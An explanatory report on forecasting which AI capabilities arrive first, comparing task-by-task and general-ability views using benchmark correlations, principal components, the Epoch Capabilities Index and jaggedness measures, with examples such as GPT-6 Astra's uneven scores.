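# Which AI Capabilities Arrive First: Forecasting from Tasks and from General Capability

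## Two pictures of how AI capabilities arrive

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what AI systems will be able to do and when. This includes predicting the order in which capabilities will arrive, such as whether a system will write working software before it can guide a laboratory experiment, or find a security hole in a program before it can carry out a whole attack. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to this order, because AI systems often manage tasks that people find very hard and fail at ones that people find easy.

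GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. Two months later, in *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed the same model pictures with short questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three tries at each. Three people working separately had each answered all of those questions correctly.

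Both numbers call for caution. The 98% is the developer's own figure, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the problems, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the tier, with solutions. That access does not obviously explain the success of OpenAI's models, since five of the eight problems that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Su and colleagues, who work at OpenAI's competitor ByteDance, removed questions that models already answered well, so 27.5% is not an estimate of how often Astra miscounts in everyday use.

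The contrast does not depend on that filter. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, generated 85 picture puzzles that require a viewer to scan, trace or compare. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 10.6%.

### Tasks, capabilities and the tools for measuring them

A task is a piece of work with a definite start and a result that someone can judge, such as counting eggs or fixing a bug. A capability is the ability to do a kind of task, and it belongs to a model together with its setup. When Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, scores on the same puzzles rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%.

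A model's competence is uneven, or jagged, when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks do not match how hard people find those tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are uneven too. Under this definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Scores also depend on the software supporting the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with proprietary supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral version.

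A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, the nonprofit that produces the best-known estimates, tests models on a large suite of tasks that people have also completed and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

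### Four things "arrive" can mean

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will be able to fix software bugs by a certain year. Any of four distinct events could make the forecast come true, and people who argue about timelines often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding definition of arrival is success in a test, where the best model, in a favourable setup, completes the task half the time. Much of the published evidence on trends uses this definition. A 50% time horizon, for example, is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

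The time horizon is shorter when a model must succeed more reliably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), citing an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that completes four-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Unsupervised paid work needs near-perfect reliability, and the horizon at that level is far shorter and much less certain.

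People also use AI tools before the tools are reliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher at the company nonetheless used $2,400 worth of these tools a day, at list prices. That makes sense if failures are easy to spot and trying again takes little effort. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of reliability, and vice versa.

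The last stage is replacing a person's work or, for dangerous capabilities, causing actual harm. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, notes that pocket calculators have beaten people at arithmetic since the 1960s, yet there are still accountants. Evidence of harm differs by field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the science, describes growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Acting on test results before any harm occurs is the only sensible approach when the harm could be a pandemic, but a company's decision to do so is not evidence that the harm has occurred.

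In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work inside AI companies lags well behind what benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. A lag is plausible, but the claim that it is growing relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, which is a short period for judging a trend.

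### Each task on its own date

In one picture of AI progress, every task has its own arrival date, and a forecaster has to estimate the dates more or less one at a time.

Economists were the first to forecast from tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. Their answer was routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They expected computers to help people with problem-solving and complex communication, not replace them, and found that American employment had shifted accordingly between 1960 and 1998. Their dividing line suited an earlier kind of computing. Language models learn from examples, and they now write software, a task that nobody could have reduced to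 rules in advance. Looking at tasks rather than whole jobs has held up much better. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that where a job contains many tasks, as most do, "some tasks will be automated and some will not".

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to advanced AI. He described a growing stock of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. Some of these services help develop new ones. Together they could cover any task people want done, so no single system would have to be the general agent that many writers had imagined. On this account, the order in which capabilities arrive depends heavily on where developers put their effort.

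The industry has since built general-purpose models instead of many narrow ones, which counts against a literal reading of Drexler. But developers still train those models in particular skills, and the results differ by skill. In OpenAI's figures on its own research, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, says in Metz's article that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills".

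### One rising ability, with tasks in order of difficulty

In the rival picture, a single underlying ability, A, grows over time, and each task has a difficulty, d. A task becomes doable when A passes its d, so tasks become doable in order of difficulty. A forecaster then needs only the trend in A and a list of tasks ranked by difficulty. In the task-by-task picture, each task has its own A, which grows at its own speed, so a ranked list is not enough to predict the order in which tasks become doable.

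In this picture, the ranking of tasks reflects their difficulty for models, so it need not match the human ranking, and a model need not be equally good at everything. Perhaps counting eggs is harder for models than research mathematics. If so, Astra's two scores are compatible with a single ability, though they look odd to a person.

Differences between models in the order of their capabilities would count against the single-ability picture. Su and colleagues tested eight models and found mixed evidence. All eight did worst in the same category, which combines counting with locating things in a picture that match an abstract description, and this suggests a shared order. But GPT-6 Astra, the best overall at 65.6%, scored 58.0% at reading text in images, while Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max scored 62.7% despite a slightly lower overall score. Unless that reversal is noise, a single ability cannot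 explain it. Even the shared order could have a more mundane cause, since developers train their models in similar ways on similar data. Eight models and one benchmark are too few to settle the question, which requires statistics over many tests.

The choice between the pictures matters for dangerous skills. If each task has its own arrival date, AI could become skilled at attacking computer networks years before it becomes skilled at designing a pathogen, and a developer might hold one of these skills back while the rest advance. If one general ability drives everything, dangerous skills arrive along with the others, and developers can anticipate them by tracking a general measure of progress.

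### Where the idea of unevenness came from

This observation is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Seeing and walking turned out to need far more computation than high-level reasoning. Few people now use the kind of program Moravec was writing about, but his point about physical skills still holds. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

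The word "jagged" goes back to an experiment with management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting. One set of 18 tasks concerned a new product for an imaginary shoe company. GPT-4 did this kind of work well, and the paper calls such work "inside the frontier". Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their output more than 40% higher.

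The researchers also built a task to lie outside the frontier. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet figures were misleading without hints from the interviews. People who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than people who worked alone. So the same tool helped similar professionals with one assignment and hurt their performance on another that looked no harder. This is strong evidence that the frontier exists, but it doesn't show how much work lies beyond it, because the researchers designed that single task to defeat the model. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so neither the gains nor the loss should be taken to describe current systems.

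In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how AI models do some tasks extremely well and fail badly at others. He wrote that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this unevenness with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.

Some weaknesses shrink within months. In April 2026 Metz reported that leading systems failed to master any of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, even on the neutral setup. Counting has improved more slowly. Bengio and colleagues listed it among the weaknesses of leading systems in February, and it was still one in November, although Astra scored 27.5% on the questions that Su and colleagues collected, well above the 10.7% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. New weaknesses can also appear. In *Astra 6.2’s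 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI's later version, Astra 6.2, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was in the past. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine the two pictures. In their account, a model has a floor of general ability, with spikes of particular skill above it. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, because planning a biological attack or a cyberattack draws on reasoning, coding and subject knowledge. But someone who tracks only general ability can still be surprised by a spike.

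They also propose a way to put a number on unevenness. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

This expresses each score as a distance from typical human performance. Values are cut off beyond a limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one very large lead cannot dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z values across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, does better on both, at 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and its performance is more even, with a J of 0.91.

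A calculation with two tasks can't establish the trend, and Morris and colleagues present it only as an illustration. Because of the cut-off, a model that beat people by more than three standard deviations at everything would score zero, or perfectly smooth, however unequal its margins. More importantly for forecasting, J describes the spread of one model's skills at one moment. Testing whether a rising floor comes before the spikes requires a series of models. Morris and colleagues expect that it does, but present no data to test this.

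## How far one general ability explains test scores

If a single ability accounted for most of what models can do, a model that beat another at mathematics would usually beat it at coding and science questions too. To check this, researchers build a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then measure how strongly the columns correlate.

Different AI benchmarks rank models quite similarly. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in pairs, using the models that had taken both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation would put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. Subject made surprisingly little difference, with a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding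 tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI points out that part of this agreement is uninteresting. GPT-2 (2019) will score below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) on almost any test, so benchmark scores tend to correlate more across models from many years than across models from a single year. A high correlation across years could mean that two skills are connected, or only that both have improved.

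### Principal components

Principal component analysis summarizes the table with a few numbers per model. It first rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. A component's share of the total variance measures how much of the table it can reproduce by itself.

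When the weights on the first component are all positive and about equal, it is close to an average of the scores, which makes it a natural measure of general capability. Its size follows from the correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For 12 benchmarks with r = 0.79, the first component explains 81% of the variance. A dominant first component and high correlations are therefore the same finding in two forms, so neither adds evidence for the other.

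In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with the main ones ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI checked which components were more than noise by comparing them with components from random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than its random counterpart, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The figure of one half may be a little high because few models have scores on every test. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which probably makes the table look more orderly than complete scores would.

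### The Epoch Capabilities Index

There is no need to fill gaps if models and benchmarks sit on the same scale. That is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score from whichever benchmarks it has taken. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

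expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As C rises past D, the expected score follows an S-curve towards 100%, which is steeper when α is larger.

Suppose a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, and both have a slope of 0.2. Under the formula, the second benchmark is 22 points harder than the first. Knowing this gap, we can compare a model that has taken only the hard test with one that has taken only the easy test. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible.

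The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

One number per model can account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the cells in the full table. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% when the threshold was 25. The models span several years, so easy comparisons between old and new models raise these figures, as they do the correlations.

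The errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills.

The index also correlates with METR's time horizons. In the same study, capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly double the time horizon.

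### From difficulty to dates

The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, but newer models still score higher. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's later estimate, which includes models from the summer of 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five months of progress.

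A growth rate converts differences in difficulty into differences in time. If ability grows by 15 points a year, a task 15 points harder than another should become achievable a year later, and a task 5 points harder, four months later.

This holds only if the slopes are equal. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Solving the formula for the ECI at which a model should reach a given score produces this table:

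| Expected score | ECI needed on WeirdML | ECI needed on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 139 |
| 50% | 145 | 145 |
| 80% | 163 | 152 |

At 15 points a year, models would reach 20% on WeirdML about nine months before they reach 20% on ARC-AGI, but they would reach 80% on WeirdML about nine months after they reach it on ARC-AGI. The order therefore depends on the success rate being forecast, even though a single ability drives both scores.

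A more serious problem is that forecasters care most about tasks that models can't do yet, and scores are least informative about those. If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, its difficulty could be 20 points above the best model's ability or 60, because the bottom of the S-curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The index is therefore best at ordering tasks on which some models have already begun to succeed. Forecasters have to guess the difficulty of harder tasks by other means.

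The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so anyone who uses it to predict hacking ability is assuming that hacking ability follows the same trend as performance on the mathematics, coding and reasoning tests in the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity tests to produce a separate cyber score.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Its method scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores can't show whether one domain is advancing faster than the other over the long run. They can still show that a model is unusually strong at mathematics for its general level.

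### How often the order would reverse

Real tasks won't arrive exactly in order of difficulty, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each task has an offset that makes it easier or harder for models than its rank implies. Suppose also that the offsets are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

Take two tasks whose difficulties are d points apart. The harder task arrives first if the easier one's offset exceeds the harder one's by more than d. The difference between two independent offsets has a standard deviation of s√2, so the probability of a reversal is

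Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below x. The results for two sizes of offset are:

| Gap in difficulty, d | Time gap at 15 points a year | Chance of reversal, s = 5 | Chance of reversal, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 months | 24% | 36% |
| 10 points | 8 months | 8% | 24% |
| 15 points | 1 year | 2% | 14% |
| 30 points | 2 years | under 0.1% | 2% |

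With s = 5, a forecaster would often be wrong about the order of tasks a few months apart and hardly ever about the order of tasks a year apart. Ten tasks spaced five points apart form 45 pairs, and the forecaster would get about three of them in the wrong order, mostly pairs of neighbouring tasks.

The value of s is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. Five points is at least plausible, since Epoch AI illustrates its domain scores with a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. If s were ten, one in seven pairs would reverse even when their members were a year apart.

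The assumption of independence is less plausible, because tasks that draw on the same skill will tend to be early or late together. If their offsets have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to s√(2(1 − ρ)), and with ρ = 0.5 the chance of a reversal at d = s = 5 falls from 24% to 16%. So the order within a family of related tasks is easier to predict. But the whole family can arrive well before or after its expected date, and averaging over more tasks from the same family does little to reduce that error. For someone monitoring a single dangerous field, this error would matter more than a few adjacent tasks arriving in reverse order.

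### One ability or the passage of time

One component might dominate mostly because newer models are better at everything. Researchers can test this by controlling for release date. For each benchmark, they subtract the score typical for a model's release date from the model's actual score, then repeat the analysis on the differences.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for the 19 models that had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That is still most of the variance, so even among models from the same period, those that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others.

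The answer is less certain for a larger set of newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covers 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and 96 of them have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but sets aside the variance peculiar to each benchmark. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that benchmarks share, and release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so these data don't establish how much of the factor's dominance is due to release date.

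Zhu also asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something separate from general capability. Four of the twelve benchmarks do this, including GDPval, which compares models on professional assignments, and τ³-Banking, which simulates banking workflows. The two tests he applied gave conflicting results.

Once the effect of release date was removed, a comparison with random data supported only one factor for the whole table. If the four economic benchmarks measured a distinct ability, they should have formed a factor of their own.

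In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, first using a single average and then using three factors. If one number captured everything the benchmarks have in common, the extra factors would not help. With ridge regression, a linear method that guards against overfitting, the average explained 77% of the variation in hidden economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors reduced squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions for the other eight benchmarks improved by a similar amount, so the additional structure isn't specific to economic work.

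The result reversed when Zhu used two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups. With these methods, three factors predicted the economic scores much worse than the single average did, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more weight, because trees did worse than ridge regression even with the average alone, and 96 rows are not much for them to learn from. Still, the gain from using three factors in ridge regression is small and depends on the choice of method. A forecaster who relied on one index would apparently lose only a little information about individual skills.

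Krakauer claims that the general factor has begun to break up as developers specialise, but his evidence comes from few models. On four benchmarks, he finds that the first component held 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following half-year, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would hold at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer says that four models cannot confirm a second factor. When he added models one by one without dropping the old ones, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout. Zhu's newer data do not look like a break-up either, since the first principal component holds 79% of the total variance.

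Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and examines the correlations that remain. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised strengths beneath the general factor. But the average is mostly an artefact, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights. Each model's remaining scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, which alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. These pairings make sense, but with only 19 models they are weak evidence.

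### The Claude component, and two explanations

Epoch AI calls its second component "Claudiness". The component is easy to interpret, though its statistical support is weak. It gives high weights to tests of agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions, often by operating a computer. The weight is 0.42 for The Agent Company, a simulated workplace, and 0.35 for OSWorld, a test of computer use. The weights are negative for video understanding (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that score highest on the component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

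This matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, since the company concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Improving one skill evidently did not improve every other skill equally. Epoch AI uses the example to give two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in test scores.

In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. That ability is the only thing developers can raise, and raising it makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, performance depends on many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve all of the abilities.

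The program AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

Both explanations predict much the same table of scores, so researchers have not been able to tell from years of benchmark results which is right. Controlling for release date doesn't help much, because a developer with more money, staff and chips than its rivals could improve every skill at once. Its models would then lead in every skill even if no single ability existed.

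The deep explanation fits the view that one general ability is rising, while the contingent explanation fits the view that each task has its own arrival date. If the contingent explanation is right, a skill that nobody funds could stall while the index keeps rising. Progress across the board would then last only as long as investment did, and the index would reflect spending patterns as much as ability.

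Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. This is hard to test because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. It is also hard because benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract the most attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

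Developers are also paying for specialised training data, including simulated work environments for particular industries. This spending would be strange if one general ability determined performance on every task, so Epoch AI regards it as stronger evidence for the contingent view than the Claude component is. But it isn't decisive, because practice in one industry might also improve performance in others. Training a model in one skill and measuring how its other skills change would give more direct evidence.

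### Four abilities, with people on the same scale

All these analyses compare models only with each other, so they can't reveal weaknesses that all the models share. If every model fails a test, the scores on that test don't vary, and no component can reflect it. One general factor could therefore explain the differences between models even if their strengths and weaknesses looked bizarre compared with a person's.

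In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found this combination. They confirmed a general factor in 156 models across ten benchmarks, then gave ten recent models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain any. People mainly struggled to remember their moves, and eleven of them averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of those moves. Models struggled to use information that was in front of them. GPT-5 also had a record of its moves, but it scored 0.63 when the boxes were shown only as an image and 0.99 when a text description was added.

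A statistical model from September 2026 deals with this by extending the ECI from one ability to four and including people as test-takers. On ARC-AGI, most people score close to perfect, and on GPQA-type science questions people without the right training score near chance. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single index can reproduce both orders. The expected score in the extended version is

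g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where S is the same S-curve as before. The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities, the a values are how much the benchmark depends on each ability, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That may be too generous for real projects that need several skills at once. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every skill, but the calculation did not settle on a stable answer.

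The human side consists of nine levels. They include average people, skilled generalists, experts in the relevant field, committees of each, and top performers, along with two levels for high-school students. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Axis | Typical tests | Position around September 2026 | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry and physics questions, FrontierMath | Above all nine human levels | Already passed |
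| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, remote freelance work | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unclear, as no leading model has taken the main tests | None |

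There is reason to doubt the position on science, because models passed every human level on this axis in 2023, long before they did any notable research. The tests reward broad recall, which people are bad at. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance, and even specialists with doctorates score 43% on one of the chemistry sets. The fluid-intelligence dates rest on data from before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and its result on the newer ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggests that these dates may be too late.

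Four abilities fit the data much better than one, even on scores left out of the calculation. Some of this advantage probably comes from explaining how people differ from models, so it doesn't show that models differ from each other along four strong dimensions.

Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Scores alone were not enough to determine the axes, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The researchers therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a product family probably improves on the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second builds some progress into the estimates that the forecasts extrapolate.

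Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human levels differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four, models are about to pass every human level on agentic tasks but have not yet caught up with average people on abstract puzzles. In all ten runs, models pass the human levels in science first and on the puzzles last, but the dates differ by months to years.

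## Why competence is uneven, and whether one skill can be held back

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why AI systems are better at some tasks than others, and each implies a different order in which capabilities will arrive. The explanations matter most for tasks that every model still fails, because test scores are little help in predicting when models will succeed at them.

### Training data

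Language models learn by predicting text, so they should first become good at things people write about a lot. On this account, programming and exam subjects come early because the web is full of code, textbooks and worked answers. Skills that people rarely write down, such as judging by feel whether dough needs more water, should come later.

A model may learn a subject from surprisingly little text about it, though. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French even though its training documents were in English, with occasional snippets of French. Some text also improves a skill without containing any knowledge of the subject. The number of documents about a task is therefore only a rough guide to when models will master it.

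The order in which capabilities have arrived so far broadly fits the data account, but that is weak evidence. Mathematics and programming have plenty of text, but a program can also check their answers, and they require neither vision nor physical action. Each of these causes would lead us to expect them early. Experiments that remove a subject from the training data are more informative because they change only one cause.

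### Answers that a program can check

After learning from text, models practise on problems set by a program, which checks each answer and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The result of the check is called a verifiable reward, and it works for mathematics problems with known answers and for code that comes with tests. Since nobody has to mark the attempts by hand, a developer can run millions of them. The AI researcher Jason Wei has concluded from this that AI will first solve the tasks that are easy to check.

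Counting objects in a picture does not fit this claim well. A program can check a count as easily as a sum, yet counting was still among the worst skills of leading models in late 2026. Developers may not have trained models on it much. If so, the order in which skills arrive depends on what developers choose to train as well as on what they could train.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate the cost of doing a task from the cost of checking it. Their cost of automating task i is

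c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

Here H_i is the task's uncertainty, which is high when the right answer depends on many things that are expensive to measure. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is private data, such as a company's own records. AI takes over the task when c_A falls below the human wage, w.

Although Catalini and colleagues describe the frontier as jagged, this formula implies that AI takes over tasks in a fixed order. AI takes over a task when H_i is less than w × K_C × (A + K_IP). That threshold is the same for every task, so as it rises, AI takes over tasks from lowest H_i to highest, just as it would if one general ability were growing. The order can change only if private data help with some tasks more than others, which they surely do, since hospital records are more useful for diagnosis than for drafting contracts. With a separate K_IP for each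 task, the model gives each task its own date.

The cost for a person to check the result is

c_H(i) = w(S) × t(i) / S

where t(i) is how long it takes for the outcome to become clear, S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the wage that such experience commands. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the work but raises the wage. If someone with twice the experience earns three times as much, checking costs 50% more.

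AI can safely take over a task if automating it is cheap and checking the work costs no more than people will pay. If automating it is cheap but checking costs more than that, the task falls in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where companies are tempted to use AI without checking its work. Tasks that remain expensive to automate stay with people, whether or not anyone can check them.

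So automatic checks help a developer train a skill, while affordable human checks help a customer rely on it. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short code, which users could judge in seconds. That supports their account of adoption, but it is weak evidence about which capabilities models acquired first. H_i is also hard to measure for a real task, so the formula is more useful for explaining an order afterwards than for forecasting one.

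### Perception and physical action

Models trained mainly on text should do best on tasks given as text, next best on tasks that involve pictures or a computer screen, and worst on physical work.

The best evidence for this comes from changing only the format of a task. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching game, GPT-5 played almost perfectly when it had a text description as well as the image, so it could evidently plan the search but had trouble reading the picture. Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles suggest something similar, since models did much better when they could write programs to analyse the images, though still far worse than people.

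Computer use is improving quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the areas where the model improved most over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Physical work is further behind, and robots still fail at most household tasks. But robots also need their own hardware and training data, so poor perception alone can't explain those failures.

### Missing context and memory

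An employee knows what a customer complained about last year and which of the boss's instructions are serious, but a model has only its training data and what someone has put in front of it. Its training also stops at a fixed date, so it doesn't normally learn from its work as a new employee would. On this account, models will be able to do self-contained tasks first and tasks that depend on months of shared history much later, even if every step is easy.

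In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new model and letting it go first. He wins every time, and when he asks why he is so good, the models suggest, for example, that he must be reading robot minds. They had not grasped that simultaneous moves are impossible in a chat. One newer model, o3-mini, recognised that he was choosing moves to beat it but was still confused about taking turns. This anecdote is about models that are now old, but it shows how a model can have learned the rules of a game and still misunderstand the situation it is in.

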